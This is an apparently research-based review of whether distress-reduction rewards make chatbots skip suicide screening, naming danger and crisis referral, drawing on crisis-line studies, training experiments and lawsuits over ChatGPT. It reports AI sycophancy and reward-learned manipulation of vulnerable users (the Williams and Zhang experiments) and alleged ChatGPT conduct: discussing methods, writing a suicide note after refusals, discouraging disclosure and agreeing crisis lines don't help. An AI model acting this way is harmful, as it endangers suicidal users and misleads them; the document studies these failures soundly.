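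Kalafat and colleagues measured distress, hopelessness, anxiety and the feeling of being overwhelmed in 1,617 callers at the start and end of the call, and again roughly two weeks later in about half of them. All four fell during the call and fell further by the follow-up, but 11.7 per cent had had suicidal thoughts since the call. *National Suicide Prevention Lifeline* (2014) describes similar falls in callers' own ratings of crisis and suicidality, but cautions that they can't definitely be attributed to the call without a control group.

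Outside observers saw less improvement than callers reported. Mishara and colleagues had researchers listen silently to 1,431 calls to an American network. The callers improved on average, but many measures didn't change significantly. In a later study of 1,206 calls to suicide prevention centres in Quebec, observers rated suicidal urgency on a seven-point scale, from thoughts without a plan to a decision to act within 24 hours. Urgency fell in 16 per cent of calls, rose in 7.8 per cent and stayed the same in 76 per cent.

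These improvements can't be credited to screening, because counsellors often left it out. In Mishara's American study, they didn't ask about suicidal thoughts in 50.5 per cent of calls. Comparisons between services are more informative. Ramchand and colleagues monitored 241 calls to ten Californian hotlines, some of which belonged to the national Lifeline network. Counsellors at Lifeline centres asked about current suicidal thoughts in 77 per cent of calls, compared with 52 per cent at the other hotlines, and the odds that a caller's distress would fall were 2.7 times as high at Lifeline centres. The two groups may have differed in other ways, such as training or the callers they attracted. Still, if asking about suicide usually left callers much worse off, we would expect distress to fall less often at Lifeline centres.

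The best crisis-line experiment suggests that the rest of the conversation matters more than the number of screening questions. Gould and colleagues introduced a training course called ASIST to Lifeline centres in a random order and monitored 1,507 calls. Callers who spoke to trained counsellors had 74 per cent higher odds of becoming less suicidal during the call and 46 per cent higher odds of becoming less overwhelmed. The trained counsellors were more likely to explore callers' reasons for living and ambivalence about dying, but no more likely to ask about plans, intent or past attempts. So a developer can't expect adding those questions alone to improve users' mood by the end of a conversation. This is no reason to leave them out, since a counsellor needs the answers to judge the danger.

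Written crisis chats resemble chatbot conversations more closely than phone calls do, and their results are modest. *Low-threshold secondary and tertiary suicide prevention measures* (Spahn, Spangenberg and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 13,130 people who used the Lifeline's online chat. Two thirds of the suicidal users found the chat helpful, and 45 per cent said they were less suicidal by the end. Mokkenstorm and colleagues rated 526 logs from a Dutch crisis chat, in which 20.2 per cent of users seemed to feel better and 33.1 per cent did not. Spahn and colleagues count this study as positive overall, while Hoffberg and colleagues quote its description of a "mixed picture". A reward for reducing distress would give many of these conversations a mediocre score, even though trained people conducted them.

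### Whether people follow a referral

A referral can help only if the person acts on it, usually after the conversation has ended. Hoffberg and colleagues and *National Suicide Prevention Lifeline* give these figures for human crisis lines:

| People with a referral | Share who followed it | When |
|---|---|---|
| 392 callers referred to mental health care | 33.2% had made or kept an appointment | About 2 weeks |
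| Suicidal callers with a new mental health referral | 35% had made or kept an appointment | 2 to 4 weeks |
| 654 Lifeline callers referred to health care | 41.9% followed through | About 2 weeks |
| Veterans Crisis Line callers, new to veterans' health care | 71% attended in person | Within 7 days |
| Veterans Crisis Line callers, already using that care | 91% attended in person | Within 7 days |

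Counsellors on the veterans' line can refer a caller to a suicide prevention coordinator inside the same health system, which may explain much of the difference. The veterans' figures also come from medical records, while the others come from interviews with callers researchers could reach. In the group of 654, 76.7 per cent of people already in treatment followed the referral, compared with 26.1 per cent of those who were not. Many successful referrals therefore return people to care they already have. A user with no therapist and no insurance is much less likely to act on a referral.

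An automated system can raise the numbers a little. In *Randomized Controlled Trial of an Online Machine Learning-Driven Risk Assessment* (2019), Jaroszewski, Morris and Nock tested one on Koko, a peer-support app that Morris co-founded. Software identified 1,580 users whose posts suggested a crisis, with human moderators handling uncertain cases. A scripted bot asked these users what was wrong. If they reported serious concerns, it also asked about suicidal thoughts, plans and past attempts. It showed everyone a list of crisis services.

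Half the users then carried on as usual. The bot asked the other half how likely they were to try the services, and 21.8 per cent answered "very likely". It invited the rest to pick from a menu what was holding them back and read a short reply. More than half said they just wanted to chat, 42.5 per cent didn't want anyone to call the police, and 30.7 per cent felt their thoughts were too intense. Those who feared the police, for instance, read in their reply that police interventions happen in under one per cent of cases.

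A median of 11 hours later, 48.9 per cent of users in the second group said they had used a crisis service, compared with 39.8 per cent of the others. That is about one additional person using a service for every 11 who received the intervention. But only 41.3 per cent of participants answered the follow-up. If everyone who didn't answer had not used a service, the shares would be 20.5 and 16.1 per cent, or one additional person for every 23. The answers are also self-reported, and people may have given the ones they thought were expected.

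Because both groups saw the list, the trial can't show whether it helped, and it didn't measure distress or self-harm. Nearly three quarters of the users who rated the bot said it had done a good job of helping them, with no significant difference between the groups, so the additional questions about referrals didn't noticeably annoy them. The share was somewhat higher among users who had contacted a crisis service (79.2 per cent) than among those who hadn't (70.2 per cent). A reward based on this rating and delayed by half a day might therefore credit a successful referral, although satisfied users may have been more willing to follow the bot's advice.

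A Dutch trial of a similar message didn't repeat the success. Van der Burgt's *Breaking Down Barriers to a Suicide Prevention Helpline* used the anonymous self-test on the national helpline's website, where 70 per cent of people score high for suicidal thoughts but fewer than 10 per cent go on to the page about contacting the helpline. Spahn and colleagues report that the trial covered 772 visitors with severe suicidal thoughts and little motivation to call. After the message, 33.1 per cent used the link to the helpline, against 35.7 per cent in the control group, although visitors who saw the message said they were more likely to make contact later. The Dutch result is more sobering because the trial recorded use of the link instead of relying on memory, but it tested a less willing group of people.

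It is even harder to establish whether referrals prevent suicide. Chan and colleagues matched older users of a Hong Kong helpline with coroners' records over four years, in the only study that Hoffberg and colleagues rated at low risk of bias. The users' suicide rate was 2.6 times that of the general older population. This shows that helplines reach people at high risk, but not how many would have died without one.

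People who have used crisis services often believe the contact saved them. Johnson and colleagues interviewed 155 users of the Veterans Crisis Line whom counsellors had referred to a suicide prevention team. Gould reports that 72.9 per cent said the line had helped keep them safe, and nearly 83 per cent of the suicidal callers said it had helped stop them from killing themselves. Spahn and colleagues describe a separate study of follow-up calls, in which 79.6 per cent of clients said the calls had stopped them from killing themselves.

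Some experimental evidence also supports human follow-up. In a trial that Dazzi and colleagues describe, people who received a phone call one month after a suicide attempt were less likely to attempt again over the next year than people who received no call. However, a human made the call in both this trial and the follow-up study.

### Asking, naming and referring over time

The evidence supports different conclusions for each crisis step and each period:

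| Crisis step | Next message | End of the conversation | Following days and weeks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asking about suicide | Unmeasured for suicide questions; small average rise in distress after questions in general | No average rise in distress in trials, though a minority feel worse | No average rise in distress or suicidal thoughts |
| Naming the danger | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown; untailored feedback on depression may carry some risk |
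| Referring | Distress falls after information in general, perhaps because of timing | No separate estimate | Often a third to two fifths follow through; effect on suicide unknown |

Asking about suicide may briefly increase the distress a person expresses, but a lasting increase is unlikely for most people. This weakens the argument that rewarding reduced distress discourages chatbots from asking if the developer scores the whole conversation, but the argument remains fairly strong if each reply is scored separately. Even with whole-conversation scoring, the argument could still hold, because the trials compare suicide questions with neutral questions or none, whereas in chatbot training the alternative is reassurance. No study here measures whether asking brings as much relief as reassurance by the end of the conversation.

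To find out whether naming the danger, as in "I'm worried about you", lowers the chatbot's reward, a developer would have to test it. Testing several wordings would be better, since the ASIST trial and the interviews with young adults both suggest that how it is said matters.

Referral may not lower mood at all when the offer is timely and suits the person. The greater difficulty is that its benefits come too late to count towards a reward that stops at the last message. Callers make appointments over the following days or weeks, and most of the Koko users who contacted a service did so within hours of leaving the conversation where they saw the list.

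## What have training experiments shown?

No published experiment appears to have trained a chatbot only to reduce distress and then measured how often it asks about suicide, names the danger and refers the user to help. A developer could test this fairly simply by recording how often a model takes these steps in a fixed set of high-risk conversations, training it on a distress-reduction reward, and running the same conversations again. A second copy of the original model, trained on the same simulated users with a different reward, would show whether any change came from the distress-reduction reward or from extra training of any kind.

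Developers of the most similar systems have measured outcomes other than crisis referral and escalation. Wang and colleagues tested RLVER on empathy, casual conversation, mathematics, coding and following instructions. Zhu and colleagues evaluate models with the simulator's final score, so omitting a crisis step lowers a model's score only if the simulated user responds badly to the omission. Other projects include safety in the reward. *TherapyGym* (2026) rewards therapeutic skill and safety together, and clinicians' average rating of the model's skills rose from 0.15 to 0.57. Because the reward was combined, this result can't show how rewarding skill alone would have affected safety. A safety rubric also doesn't guarantee that a model will take crisis steps. *Training language models in simulation for psychiatric intake* (2026) reports that Google DeepMind's psychiatric intake model failed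 to escalate in 33 of 256 adversarial scenarios.

### Removing the safety reward from CoPoLLM

The closest test comes from *Cognitive Policy-Driven LLM for Diagnosis and Intervention of Cognitive Distortions* (Zhong, Zhu and colleagues, 2026). The paper presents CoPoLLM, a Chinese-language system that draws on cognitive behavioural therapy, which helps people question distorted thoughts such as "If I fail this test, my entire life is ruined."

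Training has two stages. First, a small planner is trained on conversations with a simulated help-seeker. At each turn it picks one of ten strategies: empathic validation, eight techniques for questioning a distorted thought, or crisis intervention, which was not an option for PPDPP's planner. GPT-4o then writes replies that follow the planner's choices, and people review the replies. In the second stage, a language model learns to imitate those replies and to label the user's distortions and level of risk.

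The planner's reward has three parts, each with a weight *w*:

reward = *w*₁ × symptom improvement + *w*₂ × strategy match + *w*₃ × safety

For symptom improvement, an evaluating model judges the quality of the reply and whether the user's distorted thinking eases over several turns. Strategy match comes from a table that pairs each distortion with suitable techniques. The best technique earns 1.8, an acceptable one 0.2, and anything else −0.5. The safety part uses fixed values:

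| User's risk | Planner's choice | Value |
|---|---|---|
| High | Crisis intervention | +4.0 |
| High | Any other strategy | −1.0 |
| None | Crisis intervention | −2.0 |

In a high-risk state, crisis intervention earns 5.0 more reward than any alternative. Zhong and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions, the planner's probability of choosing it approaches 100 per cent as the penalty for other replies grows without limit. They don't present this as a guarantee, because the actual penalty is only 1.0 and the planner sometimes acts at random to explore. The trained planner chose crisis intervention in 80.7 per cent of 938 high-risk cases and in 3.05 per cent of normal cases.

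The planner missed almost a fifth of the high-risk cases even though its input included the correct risk level, which human experts had assigned. A planner that had to guess would face a harder choice. Let *p* be the chance that a user is at high risk, and suppose the planner could otherwise use the best technique for an ordinary distortion. Ignoring the weights and the symptom reward, crisis intervention pays better when

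4*p* − 2(1 − *p*) > −*p* + 1.8(1 − *p*)

which means when *p* is above about 43 per cent. That is a high threshold compared with the 988 Lifeline's rule of asking everyone. A different set of values would move it.

Zhong and colleagues then removed one part of the reward at a time and retrained the system. GPT-4o rated the replies from 1 to 5:

| Reward | Share of high-risk cases missed | Risk management | Strategy effectiveness | Empathy |
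|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three parts | 0.31 | 4.02 | 3.55 | 4.18 |
| Without safety | 0.64 | 3.61 | 3.71 | 4.15 |
| Without strategy match | 0.46 | 3.57 | 2.96 | 3.39 |
| Without symptom improvement | 0.34 | 4.30 | 3.70 | 4.19 |

The model trained without the safety reward missed twice as many high-risk cases as the model trained with it, but its advice was rated slightly higher for effectiveness and almost the same for empathy. A developer who compared only those two ratings might well choose the model that missed more high-risk cases.

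It is less clear that rewarding symptom improvement caused the extra misses. With the safety reward removed, the planner was still rewarded for matching its strategy to the user's cognitive distortion, and the table of matches doesn't list crisis intervention for any distortion. Choosing crisis intervention would presumably bring a penalty of 0.5, while questioning a suicidal user's catastrophic thinking would bring a reward of 1.8. That rule alone could explain the extra misses. Zhong and colleagues would have had to train a version on symptom improvement alone to separate the two effects, and they don't report one.

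The version without the symptom reward is more relevant to distress reduction. Its risk-management rating rose from 4.02 to 4.30, as one would expect if rewarding improvement had competed with crisis steps. But its strategy-effectiveness rating also rose, and it missed slightly more high-risk cases than before. Zhong and colleagues calibrated the evaluating model on 432 expert-labelled examples. The labels partly covered whether the reply handled risk correctly, so the symptom reward may already have included some credit for crisis steps. A pure distress-reduction reward would lack that credit and could do more harm.

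The share of missed cases measures only detection. The model misses a case when it labels a high-risk passage as medium risk, low risk or free of distortion. It could label Maya's hint correctly and still reply by complimenting her and telling her to go to bed. The risk-management rating is closer to a measure of crisis steps, since a 5 requires an immediate and correct response such as a hotline referral, but it combines asking, naming and referring in one number. GPT-4o gave these ratings and also wrote the replies that the model learned to imitate, so its ratings may favour its own style. Three human experts also rated the systems in the main comparison and reached similar conclusions, but only GPT-4o rated the reduced versions.

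The test also appears to have been small. Nearly all the missed-case rates in the main comparison are multiples of 1/59, which suggests that it contained about 59 high-risk cases. If so, removing the safety reward raised the number of missed cases from 18 to 38, which is unlikely to be chance, while removing the symptom reward raised it only from 18 to 20, which is too small a difference to mean much. Zhong and colleagues give no margins of error for these versions, and changing only the starting model moved the full system's missed-case rate between 0.20 and 0.41.

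CoPoLLM is better evidence that rewarding crisis steps works. Human evaluators rated its risk management at about 3.75 in conversations with simulated users who spoke openly of suicide, compared with about 2.2 for the other models. In the paper's example, a user says the pain has no end and mentions thinking about suicide. CoPoLLM's reply expresses alarm for the user's safety, asks whether the user is having thoughts of self-harm right now, and urges them to call a hotline or go to an emergency department if they can't hold on. The reply takes all three crisis steps in one message, but Zhong and colleagues chose the example, and the user had already mentioned suicide.

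### Training on users who want agreement

A model trained with a distress-reduction reward can only learn what its simulated users respond to. In *Lowering the Bar for Everyone*, Zhang, Xie and colleagues (2026) tested this by changing the mix of users in RLVER. In the standard pool, 24.6 per cent of the simulated users privately want to hear that they did nothing wrong. The researchers trained copies of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with that share set at 0, 12, 24.6 or 50 per cent. The reward was still the user's final emotion score, and the model couldn't see what any user wanted.

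The researchers tested the models on 1,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they behaved badly. The forum's readers had judged half of the posters to be at fault. Two other language models marked each reply that told the poster they were not in the wrong and mentioned no fault on their part. These two models' labels agreed closely with those of human annotators.

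The starting model gave such a reply to about 34 per cent of at-fault posters. The figure rose by three to four points for every ten percentage points of validation-seeking users in training. It rose only slightly less when at-fault posters asked to be told directly if they were wrong, by an average of 11 points, against 13 for those who made no request.

Training with no validation-seeking users left the rate at 34 to 36 per cent. This counts against a simple version of the incentive argument, because users' reactions, rather than the emotion reward on its own, made this model more indulgent. By the same logic, a distress-reduction reward might leave crisis steps unchanged, or even encourage them, if the suicidal users in training respond well to being asked about suicide.

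The models became readier to clear posters of blame, whether or not the posters were at fault. The gap between the two groups did not shrink, so the models could still tell who was at fault. In a crisis, a chatbot with the equivalent change would still recognise Maya as more worrying than a user who is merely sad, but it would need a much plainer statement before asking about suicide. In the earlier calculation, most users found the question jarring, and the rate of asking fell for everyone. Zhang and colleagues have now shown this kind of averaging in a trained model, although for blame rather than danger.

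The effect persisted when Zhang and colleagues replaced the emotion score with another model's rating of the whole conversation. The rater's instructions did not mention agreement. For at-fault posters who asked for honesty, the difference between training with half validation-seekers and training with none was 13 points, compared with 17 under the emotion reward. The rater could read the user's pleased or displeased messages, and its ratings followed the emotion score closely. A developer who replaces a distress score with a general quality rating may therefore recreate the same incentive.

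None of these experiments tested how chatbots respond to a crisis. They tested single replies to written posts, and withholding criticism of someone's behaviour differs from failing to ask whether they want to die. Criticism also tends to be unwelcome, whereas many people seem to accept a question about suicide. The experiments used one family of simulators and mostly one model, and the size of the effect varied between training runs. Five of six published models trained for empathy were more lenient than their starting models towards posters who were at fault and had asked for honesty, but those models differ in many ways besides their rewards.

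An older experiment gave the model more information about each user. For *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024), Williams, Carroll and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on simulated approval, such as a thumbs-up, in several settings. In a therapy-like setting, users described a strong wish to do something harmful, and some approved when the chatbot supported this. The model gave safe answers at first, but within a few rounds of training it stopped discussing the harm and started encouraging the behaviour.

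Williams and colleagues then made only 2 per cent of users "gameable", with profiles that suggested dependence on the chatbot or a tendency to follow its advice. The model learned to encourage those users while answering the rest appropriately. Similarly, when Zhang and colleagues stated each user's goal during training, the model told almost every user who wanted validation that they were blameless, whether or not they were at fault. A supportive chatbot that remembers its users could, in principle, learn which of them dislike questions about suicide and stop asking them. If those users were few, the average rate of asking would barely change.

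The lost warnings resemble a failure to name the danger, but the therapy-like setting did not include suicide or self-harm. Its 12 topics included drinking, gambling, isolation and violence. Each conversation ended after one reply, and the reward was user approval, which can differ from relief. The users who approved of harmful support did so because Williams and colleagues designed them to.

Attempts to prevent the behaviour were only partly successful. Williams and colleagues mixed general safety examples into the training, up to 75 per cent of the data, but this had little effect on the therapy conversations. Using another model to remove harmful replies from the training data worked better but left some of the behaviour in place. Such a filter would be even less effective at catching replies that omit crisis steps, because a kind reply that doesn't ask about suicide contains nothing harmful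 to remove. The filter would need to detect when the reply should have asked.

Standard tests detected little of the change in either study. Zhang and colleagues' models scored about as usual on tests of emotional intelligence and sycophancy (the tendency to tell people what they want to hear). Williams and colleagues' models often scored no worse on tests of sycophancy and toxic language. Good scores on such tests are therefore weak evidence that an emotional-support model still asks about suicide.

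### Rewarding empathy

Developers can also reward a reply for its empathy without measuring the user's distress. In *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability*, Shi, Mehreen and colleagues (2026) ran a preliminary experiment of this kind with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. They used 3,000 single messages, each with a description of the person and the situation. The model wrote a short analysis of how the person felt, then a reply.

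A judging model scored whether the analysis understood the person, whether the reply was warm and well expressed, and whether it met the person's unspoken need. The reward combined these scores in a harmonic mean, which stays low if any one of them is low. It also included a smaller score for qualities such as accuracy and clarity, and a penalty for very long answers. After 500 training steps, the results were:

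| Test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Empathy in answers to counselling questions (1–5) | 3.59 | 3.92 |
| Honesty under pressure to contradict its own beliefs | 0.26 | 0.20 |
| Factual recall | 0.35 | 0.29 |
| Share of replies free of harmful content | 0.92 | 0.92 |

The model became more empathetic and somewhat less honest, while its general safety score did not change. The honesty test has only 125 items, so the drop in score amounts to seven or eight answers in a single training run. The score on the factual test also fell, and that decline is more convincing because the test has 500 items.

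For the safety score, GPT-4o checked replies for harmful content, including content about self-harm. It did not check whether a required question or referral was missing, so a model that had stopped asking about suicide could still score 0.92.

This reward also gives the model less reason to avoid the subject than a distress score does. A judge looking for an unspoken need might well reward a reply that asked about Maya's hint, even if she then felt worse. Each conversation contained only one message, so the reward never took the user's reaction into account. The fall in honesty is a reason to check whether the model still names danger plainly, but the study didn't test that.

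Shi and colleagues' larger experiments used supervised fine-tuning. Earlier research had found that training models to be warm made them less reliable. Shi and colleagues repeated that kind of training and added a control model trained on the same conversations without the warm rewriting. The control often lost as much accuracy as the warm model, or more. With Llama-3.1-8B, for example, the control's score on school mathematics problems fell by 0.14, while the warm model's rose by 0.02. They attribute much of the lost accuracy to training on conversations unlike the test questions. A direct test of rewarding chatbots for reducing distress would need to account for this effect. If a chatbot asked about suicide less often after training on everyday sadness, the unfamiliar mix of conversations could be the cause even if the reward was harmless.

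### Changing the instructions without training

A chatbot can also refer users less often because of its developer's instructions. In *The Supportiveness-Safety Tradeoff in LLM Well-Being Agents*, Lalwani and Salam (2026) tested six models, without training them, using three versions of the system prompt (the instructions a model receives before a conversation). One was empty, one asked for a supportive and friendly companion, and one told the model to validate the user's feelings strongly and use very warm language.

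Each model answered 80 invented messages under all three prompts, for a total of 1,440 replies. The messages concerned stress at work or school, body image and eating disorders, loneliness, and substance use. GPT-4o scored the replies from 0 to 2. Humans also rated a tenth of the replies, and GPT-4o's scores agreed reasonably well with theirs.

| Measure | No instructions | Supportive | Strongly validating |
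|---|---|---|---|
| Recognising risk | 1.60 | 1.60 | 1.26 |
| Suggesting human or professional help | 1.26 | 1.16 | 0.75 |
| Empathy | 1.69 | 1.85 | 1.84 |
| Constructive support | 1.46 | 1.43 | 1.06 |

The referral score is the closest any of these studies comes to counting a single crisis step, and it fell by about 40 per cent under the strongly validating prompt. The milder prompt achieved the same empathy with a much smaller loss, so developers gain nothing from the stronger wording. Some replies also mentioned a risk but still helped with the unhealthy plan, which Lalwani and Salam call "performative caution". This is a reason to check what a chatbot says after it mentions a risk.

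Four of the models became markedly less safe under the validating prompt, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 and MiniMax-M2 did not. The effect therefore depends on earlier training as well as on the instructions. Shi and colleagues found no general conflict between warmth and safety in their prompt tests. Their most emotional prompt raised GPT-4o-mini's share of harmless replies from 77 to 88 per cent and left Llama's almost unchanged. The results may differ because the messages did. Lalwani and Salam told another model to draft messages that described clearly unhealthy behaviour and asked for approval or help with it, then selected from the drafts, so an instruction to validate conflicted directly with safety. None of their messages concerned suicide, a topic on which many models have had specific safety training.

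Developers often combine a reward with instructions, as in RLVER, which also instructs the model to improve the user's mood. If such a model referred fewer people to crisis services after training, part of the drop could come from those instructions. To find out, a developer would need to test the original and trained models with the same prompt.

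## How have chatbots failed suicidal users?

Training experiments can isolate the effect of a reward, but they don't follow suicidal people who use deployed chatbots. Most of what the public knows about these people's conversations with chatbots comes from bereaved families, who have given chat logs to journalists or quoted them in lawsuits. In a complaint, the document that opens a lawsuit, the family's lawyers present one side's case and choose which messages to quote. These families also come forward only after a death, so their accounts can show how a chatbot fails but not how often.

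Four deaths illustrate different failures. All four people had been using ChatGPT.

| Person | Died | Main failure reported | Main evidence | Legal position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adam Raine, 16, California | April 2025 | Referrals to help while a harmful conversation continued | Parents' complaint | Sued August 2025; OpenAI denies responsibility |
| Sophie Rottenberg, 29, New York State | February 2025 | Professional help advised, but no human alerted | Full chat log | Parents chose not to sue |
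| Alice Carrier, 24, Montreal | 2025 | Agreement that crisis lines don't help | Mother's complaint | Sued June 2026 |
| Mathias Habib, 15, Lebanon | April 2026 | Explicit danger not recognised | Father's complaint | Sued October 2026 |

### Adam Raine

Adam started using ChatGPT regularly for schoolwork in September 2024, and within months he was telling it how he felt. His parents allege in their *First Amended Complaint* (Matthew and Maria Raine, 2025) that when he described feeling no happiness, ChatGPT explained emotional numbness and invited him to say more, but didn't suggest a mental health professional. They also allege that when he said it was calming to know that he could kill himself, it replied that many anxious people find comfort in imagining an escape. Neither reply is unkind, but a 988 counsellor would have asked whether he was thinking about suicide now.

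The Raines also allege that ChatGPT later answered Adam's questions about methods, offered to draft a suicide note, and encouraged him to hide the danger from his family. At one point Adam wrote that he wanted someone to find a sign of what he was planning and stop him. This was a clear opening for a referral, but ChatGPT asked him not to leave the sign out and to let their conversation be the place where someone saw him.

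OpenAI disputes the Raine family's account. It told the court that ChatGPT had directed Adam to crisis resources and trusted people more than 100 times, according to MLex's *OpenAI answers US chatbot safety complaint from family of Adam Raine* (2025). According to a report republished by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, OpenAI also blames his "misuse" of the product and cites terms of use that prohibit asking for advice about self-harm. In *Our approach to mental health-related litigation* (2025), OpenAI argues that the family quoted selectively from chats that need more context.

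Both accounts could be true, because a chatbot can recommend a crisis line and then continue the harmful conversation. The Raines counted 1,275 mentions of suicide by ChatGPT, so 100 or so referrals could easily leave most of the replies that mentioned it without one, although a single reply can contain several mentions. A developer who counted only referrals would think ChatGPT had responded well.

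The Raines allege that OpenAI's moderation software flagged 377 of the messages for self-harm, 23 of them with more than 90 per cent confidence, yet OpenAI's systems never stopped a conversation. They say the flags rose from two or three a week in December 2024 to more than 20 a week by April. If they are right, the software repeatedly detected the danger, but no useful intervention followed. It also made at least one grave error, giving a risk score of zero to a photograph that Adam sent on the day he died.

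The family is suing OpenAI for wrongful death, product liability and negligence, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025). OpenAI gave the court the chat transcripts under seal. In December 2025, OpenAI said that the family had chosen to keep only part of them sealed and that the court would decide what to make public.

### Sophie Rottenberg

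Outsiders have seen far more of Sophie Rottenberg's conversations with ChatGPT. Her mother, the journalist Laura Reiley, gave the American broadcaster NPR a log of nearly 1,800 pages, and NPR showed it to Ursula Whiteside, a psychologist who runs a suicide prevention charity. Michigan Public ran the resulting report as *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (2026).

Rottenberg had used a popular prompt from Reddit to make ChatGPT play a therapist called Harry. When she told it about her suicidal thoughts, it praised her courage and sent a six-step plan. The plan recommended a therapist and possibly medication, and suggested that she list her triggers, ways of coping and emergency contacts, including 988. Much of this resembles the safety plan a crisis counsellor would make, but a counsellor would work through it with her, whereas ChatGPT sent her a long list to complete by herself.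 Reiley suspects that the bullet points made the advice easy to ignore.

Reiley says that ChatGPT never assessed how likely her daughter was to attempt suicide. Whiteside would have talked about the suicidal thoughts first, asking what they had been like that day and what had happened just before they began. She would also have asked why Rottenberg didn't want to tell her therapist.

Rottenberg already had a human therapist, who didn't know she was suicidal. She was also living with her parents, one of them a psychologist who studies depression. Advising her to find professional help therefore didn't address the obstacle, which seems to have been shame. ChatGPT could have helped her work out what to say to the people she was already seeing.

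ChatGPT didn't alert anyone, and at the time OpenAI offered no feature for contacting a person the user trusted. NPR couldn't establish whether Rottenberg ever contacted 988. ChatGPT twice refused to write her suicide note, then wrote it when she asked a third time.

OpenAI called the case heartbreaking and said it had continued to strengthen ChatGPT's responses with advice from mental health experts. Reiley believes that without the chatbot her daughter, Rottenberg, would have confided in someone and might still be alive. Nobody can verify this, because Rottenberg might have told no one even without the chatbot.

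### Alice Carrier

Alice Carrier, a web developer, first used ChatGPT to solve computer problems. By 2024 she was asking it what to do about suicidal thoughts. Her mother, Kristie Carrier, sued OpenAI in San Francisco in June 2026. *Mother sues OpenAI, alleging ChatGPT encouraged daughter's suicide* (2026), a Reuters report in The Straits Times, describes her allegations.

ChatGPT at first told Alice to contact a crisis line or emergency services. According to the suit, OpenAI then made the chatbot sound more human, and Alice came to treat it as a friend or therapist. When she disclosed suicidal thoughts and a past attempt, it suggested a crisis line again. Alice said crisis lines weren't helpful, and ChatGPT allegedly agreed. Her mother also accuses it of validating Alice's suicidal thoughts, criticising her partner and urging her to keep chatting.

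ChatGPT would have undone its own referral by agreeing with Alice's objection. A counsellor would have asked what had gone wrong on earlier calls and who else she might talk to. The Koko trial showed that even a simple scripted bot can do some of this.

Kristie Carrier says her daughter, Alice, mentioned suicidal thoughts more than a dozen times, but OpenAI's systems never flagged the conversations for human review or ended them. OpenAI again called the situation heartbreaking and said the version of ChatGPT Alice used is no longer available, without confirming or disputing what the chatbot wrote. The suit seeks damages, warnings for users and a court order requiring ChatGPT to end conversations about self-harm automatically.

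### Mathias Habib and the lawsuits of October 2026

Mathias Habib's father alleges that ChatGPT failed to act when his son spoke openly about suicide. The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026) summarises the complaint. After Mathias mentioned a book about the Stoic philosopher Marcus Aurelius, ChatGPT allegedly became a kind of philosophy mentor and raised dark ideas about existence without being asked. The suit alleges that when Mathias asked in late March 2026 whether he should kill himself, ChatGPT romanticised the deaths of ancient thinkers and neither ended the conversation nor alerted emergency services. In April, he said he wanted to schedule social media posts to appear after his death, and ChatGPT allegedly helped him.

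Unlike Maya's remark in the earlier example that everyone would manage better without her, a request to schedule posts for after one's death takes no skill to interpret. Mathias died about eight months after OpenAI publicly promised stronger safeguards. If the allegations are accurate and he was using a newer model than Alice Carrier had used, withdrawing the older model didn't solve the problem.

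In *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026), published before this lawsuit, OpenAI asks people to reserve judgment on the lawsuits as a group, saying that first filings often leave out many of the circumstances.

Habib's suit was one of 13 complaints filed on 13 and 14 October 2026. Bernard and Hendrix (2026), in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, count eight from state attorneys general and five from private plaintiffs. The states mainly accuse OpenAI of claiming that ChatGPT was safe when it was harmful, and their examples of harm include ChatGPT assisting with suicide or failing to discourage it. The states' complaints share long identical passages, so they aren't eight independent investigations. One private suit concerns children's data. Tech Justice Law (2026), an advocacy group that represents several of the plaintiffs, says that two of the private plaintiffs,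 Mariah Hill and Garrett Works, developed psychosis after months of conversations and are now recovering.

More California cases followed after the Raines sued. Fortune (2025) reported seven that November, some involving delusions rather than suicide. In February 2026 the San Francisco court brought twelve cases together, according to National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026). The order, Superior Court of California's *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026), covers suits from Los Angeles and San Francisco. By December there were 33, including Habib's.

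A central dispute is whether ChatGPT is a product or a service. Under strict product liability, a company can owe damages for a defective product even if it took reasonable care. OpenAI argues that ChatGPT is a service, which would exempt it from those rules. The families argue that choices such as favouring emotional intimacy over safety are design defects. A ruling on this point wouldn't by itself establish why ChatGPT behaved as it did.

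### Did training rewards cause these failures?

No public evidence shows that OpenAI trained ChatGPT on a distress-reduction reward. ChatGPT is a general assistant, and the plaintiffs mostly accuse OpenAI of designing it to keep people talking. Bernard and Hendrix report that the states treat its sycophancy and its imitation of human emotion as signs of an effort to increase engagement and dependence. OpenAI says it neither tries to hold people's attention nor measures success by time spent.

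A reward for engagement would push a chatbot towards long conversations, whereas RLVER's reward for relief ignores length and PPDPP's penalises it. The Raines describe exchanges that eventually exceeded 650 messages a day, and Alice Carrier's mother says that ChatGPT urged her daughter to keep talking. Both allegations fit a reward for engagement better than one for relief. ChatGPT's agreement with Alice about crisis lines is harder to match to one reward, since it might have pleased her, comforted her and kept her in the conversation.

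The many referrals are also hard to explain by reward alone, since a chatbot that had learned only to avoid upsetting people should seldom have mentioned 988. OpenAI says it trains ChatGPT to direct people with suicidal intent to professional help, and this training evidently had some effect. The families mostly describe a chatbot that failed to ask more, to persist when the user refused, and to stop giving harmful replies.

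In late April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, and began withdrawing it within days because it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. In May, the company said it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It said this and other changes had weakened the main reward, which had kept sycophancy in check. Pre-release tests had mostly looked good, although some expert testers felt that something was slightly off.

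When explaining one update to GPT-4o, OpenAI admitted that the model's replies had become "overly supportive but disingenuous". The Raines quote this admission as evidence about the model in general, but OpenAI released the update two weeks after Adam died and more than two months after Sophie Rottenberg did, so it cannot have caused either death. Earlier versions may have been under milder pressure of the same kind. The Decoder reports that an OpenAI developer called GPT-4o "insufficiently aligned", but this remark is too vague to show what the model was rewarded for.

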